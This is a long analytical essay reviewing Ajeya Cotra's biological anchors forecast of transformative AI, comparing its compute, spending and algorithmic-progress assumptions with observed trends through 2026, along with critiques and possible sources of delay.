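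The short-horizon anchor concerns how often a model gets feedback in training, and it doesn't imply that the finished model can only do short tasks. The anchor's median requirement is about 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 methods. At the growth rate Alexander reports, 10.7 times a year from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, the largest training runs had reached the equivalent of only about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2026. More than half of the anchor's distribution lies above that, so the results so far can't rule the anchor out.

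If anything, the task results favour short effective horizons. By late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their training used about a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor's median compute requirement, so reaching this level didn't take Cotra's long-horizon training run. But task time horizons don't measure whether these models can learn an unfamiliar job over several months, which is the ability that made Cotra expect long horizons.

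### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor starts from the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP a brain performs on the way to adulthood, only ten times what AlphaStar used. Cotra thought this far too low and raised the median to 10²⁷. GPT-3 had already trained on about 100 human lifetimes of text without becoming transformative, and babies probably start with some knowledge from evolution. Christiano's comparison also found that artefacts fare worse against their natural counterparts on the cost of making them than on the cost of running them, by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

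She then marked down the probability of everything below 10²⁷ FLOP because companies would supposedly have paid for such runs already, and this moved the median to 10²⁸. Her reasoning assumes that companies knew what they would get, which is doubtful for runs a thousand times larger than any they had tried. The markdown is also a little severe. It removed about 30% of the anchor's probability, yet she describes it as close to halving the anchor's credibility.

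Cotra's discount makes the forecast later, and events have so far supported it. Effective compute passed 10²⁸ in about 2025 if it grew at Alexander's rate, and economic growth has not sped up tenfold. The comparison is loose, because algorithmic gains on today's tasks may not carry over fully to a transformative task, and a new model takes time to affect the economy. Even so, developers have now passed the whole range that Cotra discounted and the middle of the lifetime anchor, so that anchor was probably too low.

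### The genome anchor

The genome anchor makes two assumptions that have opposite effects on the estimate of training compute. It assumes the model has only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte of the human genome, which lowers the estimate. It also assumes that each piece of feedback takes between one and 32 years of experience, which raises it. The result, 3 × 10³³ FLOP, is close to the middle of the overall distribution even though both assumptions are extreme.

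Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model, which would have to perform millions of operations per parameter, while ordinary networks perform at most about a hundred. She preferred to treat the genome as a rough measure of how much a model has to learn over long horizons, while it learns everything else with less computation.

Her video game example counts against both readings. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so with one hour-long lesson per byte the training run would cost between $2 million and $3 million instead of $200 million. Researchers could have afforded that in 2020, but nobody had managed it, so the parameter count looks too low. The horizon, however, may well be too long, for the same reasons as in the neural network anchors, so it is unclear whether the anchor overstates or understates the computation needed overall.

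### The evolution anchor

One argument that 10⁴¹ FLOP is too much is that evolution was wasteful. Ecological niches determine how many animals are alive at once, so there can be more than a search for intelligence needs. Luck also affects which animals survive, so natural selection gets noisy feedback. Cotra points out that AlphaStar's training run used less computation than all living animals together perform in one second. If AI developers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals.

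Kokotajlo suggests ways a simulation could improve on natural evolution. The experimenter could start with large-brained land animals, make big brains need less energy, and feed the animals that solve puzzles. Dog breeders get results much faster than wolves evolve. He finds it plausible that such shortcuts would cut the computation needed by a factor of a million.

On the other hand, Cotra's estimate covers only nervous systems, and animals also need a world to live in. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres. If simulating the world used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, somewhat less than the animals' nervous systems use, each 10-metre by 10-metre square would get nearly 10¹² FLOP per second. That is roughly the power of a graphics card, enough for fairly detailed physics, and the total would less than double. But if simulating the surroundings of each of the 10²¹ worms took a separate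 10¹¹ FLOP per second, the total would rise by seven orders of magnitude. The answer depends on how realistic the world must be, which nobody knows.

A selection effect could also make the evolution anchor too low, because anyone who asks how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence must live on a planet where it succeeded. If evolution produces intelligence on only one in a million Earth-like planets, a single rerun of Earth's history would probably fail, and the expected computation needed to succeed would be a million times that of one rerun.

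Cotra knew of arguments in both directions and left the median at the raw figure, which she called an easy fudge. Three of the replies that Aldred (2022) collected in *AI timelines by bio anchors* are about the evolution anchor alone, although it carries a tenth of the weight. Changing the anchor by several orders of magnitude would hardly affect her median forecast, because 10⁴¹ FLOP is so far out of reach. The change matters more to people who treat the anchor as an upper limit on the computation needed. If the surroundings or the selection effect add six or seven orders of magnitude, Cotra's 90% probability that evolution's computation would be enough is harder to defend.

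### A trillion times more computation

Kokotajlo asked what people could build with a given amount of computation, rather than how much a brain-like system would need. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he imagines that every computer becomes a trillion times faster in 2016 and asks readers for the probability that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2020. A training run that took 10²³ FLOP in reality could then use 10³⁵, so a reader's answer should match their probability that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough with 2020 methods. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%. Kokotajlo gives 90%, and would give 99% if he ignored other people's disagreement.

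He describes five projects that would fit the budget:

- A version of AlphaStar the size of a human brain, trained on 30,000 different games and then on the internet.
- A language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, which people organise into large bureaucracies of copies that divide up tasks and check one another's work.
- A simulation of evolution with the shortcuts described above.
- Engineering software that tests millions of designs in very detailed simulations.
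- A search through ten billion simulated brains, each of which runs for a year.

Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine that all five would fail. But his scenario makes success somewhat more likely than the question it represents. Every laboratory in it has the faster machines for years, so researchers could use them to discover much better algorithms than those of 2020.

He also works out the effect on the forecast. If the probability that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough rises from 50% to 80%, and the extra 30 points are spread across the lower requirements in proportion to their existing probabilities, then the date by which Cotra gave a 30% chance gets a 48% chance instead. This puts the median a little after 2040, about ten years earlier than hers. Using his own estimate of 90% instead of 80% moves the median earlier by only about two more years.

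The rule for distributing those points is the weakest part of the argument. All five projects need close to the full budget, so they aren't direct evidence that a millionth of it would be enough. Knowing that a trillion dollars can build something doesn't show that a million dollars might. Kokotajlo answers that once the highest requirements are ruled out, their probability has to move to lower ones, and spreading it evenly is the natural default.

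The default of spreading ruled-out probability proportionally over the remaining possibilities can fail. Suppose a method that needs little compute has a 20% chance of working, and there is a 30% chance that the requirement exceeds 10³⁵ FLOP. Someone then shows that a different, compute-heavy method works at 10³⁵ FLOP. The 30% has to move to requirements at or below 10³⁵ FLOP, but the first method's chance of working is still 20%. Proportional spreading would raise it to nearly 29%. Kokotajlo's examples support a lower requirement than Cotra's estimate, but they are much weaker support for his own median of around 2030, which depends on putting a lot of probability far below 10³⁵ FLOP.

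In the comments on the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the simulated brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and by the same method a search through 10,000 simulated worm brains, each running for a day, would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about $3, yet nobody seemed to have produced a working simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder to simulate per neuron, because evolution can specify each of their few neurons individually. Shah pointed out that even if they were a hundred times harder, the search would cost only $300. He expected such projects to stall on choices that nobody knows how to make, such as how to connect the neurons and feed in the senses. An aerospace engineer similarly objected that the design software would often lack good experimental data on the physics. Both objections concern missing knowledge or data that more computation wouldn't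 supply, and they largely don't apply to the two projects based on games and text.

Joe Carlsmith, whose report on the brain's computing power Cotra relied on, gave a 65% chance that twelve extra orders of magnitude of computation would be enough and a 25% chance that six would. Kokotajlo estimated from this that Carlsmith would reach 50% at about ten orders of magnitude, which gives a median date of 2033 in Davidson's version of the model.

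At Alexander's growth rate, developers used up the first six orders of magnitude by about 2026. If those weren't enough, Carlsmith's probability for all twelve should fall from 65% to 40/75, or 53%. Kokotajlo once said he would put about as much probability on the first six orders as on the second six. With that split, his 90% would fall to 45/55, or 82%. If six orders weren't enough, that is evidence for a higher requirement, but developers also have fewer orders left to go.

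### Do the extremes cancel?

If the highest and lowest anchors cancel, as Alexander argues, most of these disputes made little difference. Under Cotra's weights, the three anchors below the medium horizon have 35% of the probability. The two above it, together with the 10% for "none suffices", also have 35%, so the median has to fall inside the medium-horizon anchor.

The distances balance too. Measured in orders of magnitude from the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴, and multiplied by their weights in percentage points, the anchors give

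$$\underbrace{5(-6.5) + 20(-3.5) + 10(-1)}_{-112.5} + \underbrace{15(3.5) + 10(6.5)}_{+117.5} = +5$$

Divided by the 90 points of weight, that is 0.06 orders of magnitude, which is practically nothing. Alexander is right about the arithmetic.

However, Cotra chose the weights behind this balance by judgment, so it isn't evidence that the middle is in the right place. It also doesn't offset errors that the anchors share. The estimate of the brain's speed enters the lifetime, genome and neural network anchors, which have 80 of the 90 points of weight. If that estimate is ten times too high, the weighted average requirement is too high by about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

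Her 2022 anchor also changes the balance. She gave no exact weight for it, but suppose it requires 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and takes over the long-horizon anchor's weight of 15 percentage points. The average would then fall by 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would make the forecast three or four years earlier at the growth rate she assumes after 2025.

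## How far off were the projected trends, and in which direction?

Nobody can yet check how much computation transformative AI requires, but the projected trends can now be compared with six years of data. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander compares the yearly growth that Cotra and Davidson expected with Epoch AI estimates that John Crox had used in a 2025 review of Davidson's model. The bottom three rows of the table show this comparison. The top three break down physical computation, using Cotra's settings and the Epoch AI figures that Crox used.

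| Input | Expected growth, times a year | Observed growth, times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 4 until 2025, then 1.3 | 2.6 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Length of training runs | no separate factor | 1.1 to 1.3, as a remainder |
| Physical computation | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Growth factors multiply, so each one's share of the error has to be worked out on a logarithmic scale. The share that comes from algorithms is

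$$\frac{\log(3.0/1.3)}{\log(10.7/3.6)} = \frac{0.363}{0.473} \approx 77\%$$

and physical computation accounts for the other 23%. With a gap of twelve orders of magnitude to close, correcting algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by about eight and a half years. Correcting physical computation alone brings it forward by three and a half. On these figures both errors made the forecast too late.

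### Spending, prices and longer runs

Alexander thinks Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on FLOP per dollar, and calls this an impressive achievement. He is plainly right about FLOP per dollar, since a price that halves every 2.5 years means 1.32 times as much computation per dollar each year, just below Epoch AI's range.

Cotra's spending projection is harder to score. It rose from about $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, and more slowly after that. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. That is less than half of what Cotra projected, but Cotra's projection was still proportionally far closer than the superforecasters' median of $35 million for 2024.

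Cotra's projected $1 billion training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which implies growth of 5.3 times a year from GPT-3. After 2025, her projected growth drops to 1.7 times a year. The average over 2020 to 2032 is about 2.8, the same as the expected figure in the table. Observed growth of 3.6 times a year gives only 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025. If both trends hold, actual runs will stay below Cotra's line until late 2027 and rise above it afterwards. Her projection therefore had physical compute growing too early in the first few years. Her projection of effective compute up to 2025 was still too low, because she underestimated algorithmic progress by more than enough to offset this.

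The third row covers developers running their chips for longer, for which neither Cotra nor Davidson had a separate term. Cotra's model includes longer runs in spending, because she counted rental prices and a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much. Alexander needs a separate term because he defines spending as the money that goes into chips and data centres, so running the same chips for twice as long doubles the work without raising spending.

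The contribution of longer training runs is unclear. Spending grew by a factor of 2.6 a year and computation per dollar by 1.35 to 1.6, which together would increase training computation by a factor of 3.5 to 4.2 a year. Epoch AI's direct estimate is 4.6. Longer runs could therefore account for a factor of at most 1.1 to 1.3 a year, and some of that may come from measuring the three trends over different years.

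### Where the figure for algorithms came from

Cotra wrote that she had done very little research into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper on image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six leading open-source networks from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it was as accurate as AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The 2019 network needed about 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet had, which means the computation required halved roughly every 16 months.

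Cotra had two other pieces of evidence. The time that commercial software takes to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Katja Grace's older survey of six domains suggested, on Christiano's reading, halving times of 13 to 36 months. All her evidence therefore implied an improvement of between 1.3 and 1.9 times a year.

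She then lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, because she doubted that researchers could compete directly on a transformative task and thought a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement before the total computation needed to train it halved. She added that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and that some readers would prefer to shorten the halving time.

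Cotra's adjustment roughly doubled the 16-month halving time, which accounted for about 30% of the error in the algorithmic rate. The rest was already in the 16-month estimate. Using that estimate unchanged would have moved the projected date about three and a half years earlier, still well short of the full correction. If she had instead halved it to eight months, she would have projected progress of 2.8 times a year, almost exactly what Epoch AI later measured.

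The blogger Nostalgebraist, an early critic, argued that the whole forecast was essentially an extension of Moore's law, the long-running growth in what a chip can do. Nostalgebraist also noticed the weak spot, mentioning almost in passing that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that one or two casually estimated parameters could decide the result.

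The starting point has a related problem. Cotra estimated how much less efficient machines are than brains by comparing pairs such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. In a comment that Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. They would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

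The faster algorithms improve, the more it matters which year's algorithms the estimate describes. At Cotra's rate of 1.3 times a year, it matters only moderately, because five years of progress is a factor of 3.7, but at three times a year it is a factor of 243. At that faster rate, if the comparisons describe the algorithms of 2015 or 2025, the requirement "with 2020 methods" is wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude, and the comparisons don't show in which direction.

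### Why gains at the frontier look larger

Alexander attributes the low estimate to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies by an order of magnitude depending on the difficulty of the task. Researchers have already found most of the savings on easy tasks but have plenty left to find on hard ones, which by definition include the abilities at the frontier of AI.

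Scale probably matters too. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, beats older designs at the sizes developers now use but does worse at small sizes. Anyone who measured its benefit on small models would have found little or none.

A simple formula for ability shows how this works. Suppose a model's ability C rises with the logarithm of its training computation F, so that C = k ln F + b. An advance can raise b, which helps equally at every scale, or raise k, which makes each extra unit of computation worth more. If the old method has k₀ and b₀ and the new one k₁ and b₁, the saving from reaching the old method's ability at F₀ is

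$$\ln\frac{F_0}{F_1} = \left(1-\frac{k_0}{k_1}\right)\ln F_0 + \frac{b_1-b_0}{k_1}$$

If k is unchanged, the first term is zero and the saving is the same at every compute scale, but if k is 10% higher, the saving is 2.3 times larger at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. Cotra's medium-horizon requirement is more than nine orders of magnitude above 10²⁵ FLOP, so if algorithmic improvements have been raising k, even the savings measured at today's frontier are smaller than those that apply at that scale.

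The error may also be in the other direction. Some measured gains come from fine adjustments to one family of models and don't carry over to the next. Cotra's original worry still applies, because every measurement so far covers tasks that developers can already test and improve on directly.

### Sixfold a year, give or take

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated both from 1,324 results. This makes old and new models comparable even if they have no benchmark in common.

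They then used the formula C = k ln F + b. To find k they needed models that differ in training computation but share the same algorithms and data, and they had enough results for three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly fall in the computation needed for a given ability is therefore

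$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

which is twice Epoch AI's earlier figure and more than four times Cotra's. Ability at the frontier rose by 0.55 a year in all, so algorithms supplied a little over half of the improvement. When Ho and colleagues looked instead at the models with the highest b at each date, the best measure of the algorithmic frontier, they got about ninefold.

Both numbers depend heavily on k. If extra computation adds little ability, k is small and the method attributes nearly all the progress to algorithms. The first two Llama families give gains of five and four times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives about 20. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of Llama 3.1 but had no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, the estimate would fall to between four and five times a year. The full range across the families is 1 to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues also assumed that k is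 constant, because they had too little data to test whether gains are larger at larger scale.

The range of estimates for algorithmic progress is wide enough to cover almost every position in the timelines debate. If physical computation grows 3.6 times a year, the gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in 2042 with no algorithmic progress, in 2029 with sixfold progress a year, and in 2025 with fiftyfold. Since 2025 has passed without transformative AI, anyone who believes in fiftyfold progress has to put the requirement well above the medium-horizon anchor. Even at sixfold, effective compute reached about 10³¹ FLOP in 2026, the middle of the short-horizon anchor, so the absence of transformative AI already counts against the lower half of that anchor.

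The rate may not be constant either. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, after which frontier ability rose almost twice as fast as before. Their method isn't very reliable, since it wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) points to a further speed-up. According to commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

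Ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the pace of improvement means squaring the yearly multiple of effective compute. If 10.7 was right for the earlier period, the new figure would be about 114, or about 22 at the bottom of METR's range. Using either number in a forecast would be rash, because METR's estimate was very uncertain and outsiders can't check it, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, a forecaster who replaces Cotra's 3.6 with a constant 10.7 may well be repeating her mistake in a milder form.

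### Crox's rerun

Alexander credits the 2030 date from Crox's rerun to Epoch AI's trends, but they are only part of the reason, because Crox also changed the compute requirement.

Crox raised growth in effective compute from about 2.5 times a year to about 12 times a year, which on its own moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He also lowered the compute requirement. He guessed that the AI systems of late 2024, which he put at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% takes about six more orders of magnitude of effective compute. From this Crox got a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP with 2022 algorithms, compared with Davidson's 10³⁶. The lower requirement alone gives 2032, and both changes together give late 2028.

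His headline date is a little later than this because he expected growth to slow as training runs became very expensive. In his central scenario, physical computation grows fourfold a year at first, slowing to about 2.5-fold a year by 2030. Full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028 in this scenario, in 2026 in the aggressive one, and in 2035 in the conservative one. The mean is 2030.

The observed trends alone move Davidson's date by five or six years, while the lower requirement moves it by eight. Simple division turns growth of 10.7 times a year into a date of 2032. This agrees with Crox's 2030 partly by luck, since the rerun that changes only the trends comes out two or three years later.

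The requirement is also the less certain of the two changes. Crox acknowledges that 2.5% is hard to ground in data and considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible. The six orders of magnitude are Davidson's judgment, and Crox used eight in his conservative scenario and 4.5 in his aggressive one. The change is smaller than it looks, because at threefold progress a year, 2 × 10³² FLOP with 2022 algorithms is equivalent to about 2 × 10³³ with 2020 algorithms. That is only roughly an order of magnitude below Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, and most of the cut offsets Davidson's higher starting point.

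Crox and Alexander give different figures for what the forecasters had expected, 2.5 and 3.6 times a year, and the reason is nearly all in physical computation. Crox describes the default settings of Davidson's interactive model. There, the share of world output that goes to computing grows by 19% a year, the share of computing that goes to the largest training run by 55%, and world output by 3%:

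$$1.19 \times 1.55 \times 1.03 \approx 1.9$$

Algorithms add a factor of about 1.25, for a total of 2.4, and slow hardware gains bring it to roughly 2.5. Alexander's total of 3.6 covers Cotra and Davidson together. His algorithmic factor is nearly the same, but his factor for physical computation is 2.8, probably because he counts a full yearly gain in FLOP per dollar, while Davidson's defaults make that gain very small at first. Crox and Alexander also differ on actual growth. Both take threefold algorithmic progress from Epoch AI, but for physical computation Crox uses Epoch's estimate of four to five times a year and Alexander uses 3.6.

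### Smaller training runs than outsiders thought

All of these comparisons rely on outsiders' estimates of the computation used to train each model, because the leading companies rarely publish the figure. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed some of its own figures. Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of its Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and public estimates had typically been too high.

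His colleague Sam McCandlish made the same points and said that some of the models used considerably less, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov adds in a reply there that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

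Public estimates therefore contained two errors with opposite effects on the forecast. They overestimated the growth of physical computation, which made the forecast date too early, and underestimated algorithmic progress, which made it too late. The errors cancel exactly when algorithmic progress is estimated by dividing what models can do by the computation used to train them. Correcting the computation figure doesn't change a model's measured ability, so the estimate of effective compute stays the same.

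If effective compute has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year since GPT-3, to about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026, the split depends on the true size of a frontier training run, as the table shows.

| Training run in 2026 (FLOP) | Physical growth, times a year | Algorithmic growth, times a year | Algorithms' share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 | 3.0 | 46% |
| 10²⁶ | 3.2 | 3.4 | 51% |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 | 4.1 | 60% |
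| 10²⁵ | 2.2 | 5.0 | 68% |

The first row is Alexander's. The lower rows are more consistent with Kaplan's statement that algorithms dominated, and closer to the sixfold rate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

Alexander's 10.7 is the product of two separate estimates, physical compute growth and algorithmic progress, so it is possible to make the mistake of correcting only one. Accepting a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP but keeping threefold algorithmic progress gives total growth of 7.8 times a year and a date nearly two years later. Raising algorithmic progress to 4.1 but keeping the old physical growth gives about 15 times a year and a date about a year and a half earlier.

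The disclosure also covers only one company. McCandlish told IT之家's readers that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the industry's average algorithms may be worse than the lower rows suggest. The best algorithms matter more to an anchor-based forecast than the average ones. But the company with the best algorithms may not be the one with the largest training run, in which case multiplying that run's compute by those algorithms' efficiency would give an effective compute that no company has.

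### Whether the trend was the mistake

A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong, published the same month as his retrospective, rejects his diagnosis and attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, which means letting a model work longer on each problem before answering. By the reply's estimate, GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each brought a hundredfold increase. On this view, the relation between training computation and ability that Cotra relied on has changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who attacked Cotra's report when it came out, had predicted that a change like this would make its calculations irrelevant.

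Alexander acknowledges a kink in 2024 but doubts it was the paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind. He thinks the kink was probably too small to show up on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

Figures that Kaplan published, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), give some idea of the effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewarded for good answers. They compare pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5, mainly because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, and scores 137. Reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it made useful therefore improved o1's score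 more than much better pretraining improved GPT-4.5's.

So the kink was not negligible, and a measure of algorithmic progress based on text prediction alone would miss it. But Alexander has the stronger argument here, because the kink doesn't show that Cotra's framework failed. If reinforcement learning lets a developer reach a given ability with less training computation, that gain fits the framework as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues treat it this way by including such models in their data. Even if the change was worth one or two orders of magnitude, at the observed growth rate it would explain only a year or two of the roughly ten-year error. A commenter on the reply adds that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people, which limits how far it can replace training.

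The reply also argues that rough estimates work when each of the numbers multiplied together is off by only about a factor of two. Independent errors partly cancel, so five such numbers give a total error of about a factor of five. But averaging several anchors, it argues, doesn't help when the estimator doesn't understand the thing being estimated. The reply attributes the error in Cotra's requirement to this lack of understanding. Crox's rerun gives that some support, since lowering the requirement changed the result more than correcting the trends did.

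The rule about factors of two also fails for the trends, because errors in a growth rate compound whether or not the forecaster understands AI. Cotra's estimate of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress was too low by a factor of 2.3, which is a respectable error for a number she had spent little time on. Over twelve years, however, it grows to a factor of about 23,000.

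## What could delay transformative AI after the computation is affordable?

If its trend assumptions were right, Cotra's model would correctly give the date when the computation becomes affordable, but transformative AI could still arrive later. Cotra acknowledges that developers may lack the necessary data, training environments or human feedback, that a trained system may need a lot more work, and that something may stop AI research altogether.

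Karnofsky says the forecast could be too early because it assumes computing power is the bottleneck. A developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task. In a follow-up for sceptics, he wrote that the model treats computation as the only major blocker, which it probably isn't. Epoch AI makes the milder claim that the model treats compute as "a key bottleneck".

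A commenter on Karnofsky's summary replied that compute only has to be the main bottleneck. The commenter argued that anyone who can spend over a billion dollars on computation for one training run can probably pay for the data and researchers too. Many different tasks could also be transformative, so a shortage of data or staff would have to affect all of them to delay transformative AI. Karnofsky softened his wording in response, but he still thought AI would need to be far more general than it was in 2021, or learn from far fewer examples.

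A shortage of money alone would cause only a small delay, so a longer one has to come from something that money can't buy quickly. Cotra thought that whole projects in 2020 cost 10 to 100 times as much as their final training run, and that this ratio would fall to between 2 and 10. Her spending ceiling assumes a ratio of five. If the ratio were 50, the same budget would pay for a run a tenth as large, which would mean a delay of 2.6 years at her post-2025 settings, or one year at growth of 10.7 times a year.

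### Data, environments and feedback

The amount of human feedback needed for training depends heavily on the training method. In Cotra's formula, a brain-sized network needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ pieces of feedback. Suppose each piece comes from a nine-hour task, the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, and a person spends one minute grading it. The grading alone would take more than five billion working years. At $100,000 a year, it would cost over $500 trillion, about six times the world's output in 2020. No AI company can pay for that, so the feedback would have to come from automatic tests or simulated environments.

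The alternative recipe, in which a model learns mostly by prediction and then practises on a million hour-long tasks, is far cheaper. If a person spends an hour grading each task, the grading takes 500 working years and costs $50 million. The commenter's argument about money therefore holds for this recipe but not for the other one.

Training by prediction also has a data problem, because it would take 6.5 × 10¹⁴ pieces of data, about 460 times as much as the text Chinchilla trained on. Developers would probably have to use video, simulations or text written by other models. They may also get data from people using their models. Karnofsky expected companies to collect more data on how people work with AI as it spread through the economy, and the commenter suggested that a chatbot that learns slowly from each conversation could make up for it by talking to millions of people a day.

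People develop general intelligence from ordinary experience, books and conversation, so it doesn't require an enormous supply of special data. However, evolution may have already done much of the demanding training, in which case developers would still have to find a substitute for that training.

So far, data shortages haven't stopped progress. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that AI's improvement since 2020 came from giant data centres, and that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation, have mostly held. Additional computation would have achieved much less if developers had lacked useful training data.

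The progress from reinforcement learning since 2024 also shows that developers can build useful environments, at least in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Environments for managing a department or running a long laboratory project are harder to build, because the result comes late and people may disagree about whether it was good. A shortage of environments could therefore delay the automation of such work by years without slowing progress on software.

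### Making a capable system reliable

A model that usually succeeds may still fail too often to work unsupervised. Suppose a system completes eight-hour tasks half the time, and its risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute. The longest task it completes 99% of the time is then

$$8\ \text{hours} \times \frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5} \approx 7\ \text{minutes}$$

A system that completes eight-hour tasks 50% of the time would need a task time horizon about 69 times longer to complete them 99% of the time. That is about six doublings, which would take three years if the horizon doubled every six months. The delay would be shorter if the system can notice and correct its own mistakes, and longer if the remaining failures are unusual cases that training rarely covers.

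The best models of late 2026 often finish day-long software tasks, but they could still be a few years from being reliable enough for work where one error is very expensive.

Rohin Shah, who broadly accepted Cotra's model, thought she had allowed too little for such problems. Before a developer can deploy a model profitably, it has to make the model robust and reliable and ensure that it pursues the intended goals. Shah also expected that a public backlash could delay deployment. Cotra's median was 2052, which she rounded down to 2050. Shah would have put it at 2055 or 2060 if this were his only disagreement with her.

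A reader objected that some companies can profit from unreliable AI. An investment firm, for example, can cap its losses by limiting how much money its trading system controls. Shah agreed that unreliable software can be valuable, but didn't expect a trading system to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. His reply is convincing for systems that run large parts of the economy, but weaker for AI research, where developers can test many of a model's suggestions before using them.

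### Abilities that training may never reach

Karnofsky most often heard the objection that trial-and-error training may never teach a machine everything a person can learn, however large the model. On this view, AI only imitates reasoning by matching patterns, without the true understanding that people have, and only fundamentally new methods could give it that understanding.

Karnofsky doubted that understanding something differs deeply from being very good at recognising patterns, since people's own reasoning often breaks down in unfamiliar situations. He was also unimpressed by the critics' record, because they hadn't described "true reasoning" precisely enough to predict which tasks would stay hard for AI. Even if AI does need new ideas, the forecast is too early only if researchers can't find them in the coming decades, and the search attracts more money and talent as AI becomes more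 useful.

The evidence since 2021 mostly supports him, because the methods he was defending have produced systems that can do software work that would take a skilled person a day. It doesn't establish whether such systems can also learn an unfamiliar job over several months.

If transformative AI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, more spending won't necessarily produce it on schedule. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky compares the situation to aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could build in 1920. Yudkowsky expected new ideas to make AI arrive sooner than Cotra forecast, but someone who thinks such ideas are necessary and hard to find should expect it later.

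Cotra's model already includes some of this risk, because it gives a 10% weight to the possibility that none of the anchors is enough. A critic who subtracts another 10% for unlearnable abilities may be counting the same risk twice. Raising the 10% to 25%, which Cotra considers reasonable, and reducing the other weights in proportion lowers the probability of transformative AI by 2050 from 46% to 38%. The median moves to about 2070, or somewhat earlier if the original curve is still steep just after 2050.

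### A halt to AI progress

Cotra's report says it doesn't model outside events that halt normal AI progress. Its forecast is therefore conditional on no such halt, and if one delayed TAI past the forecast date, that wouldn't mean its estimates of computation were wrong. But a reader who wants to know when TAI will arrive also needs to account for the risk of a halt.

When Cotra updated her timelines in 2022, a commenter argued that regulation could be one of the most important factors. TAI would take many decisions away from people, and governments tightly regulate nuclear power and human cloning. If computation is the key constraint, AI should be relatively easy to control, because chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Governments can also act quickly when they see a threat, as they did in 2020, when they put more than half of the world's population under some form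 of stay-at-home order.

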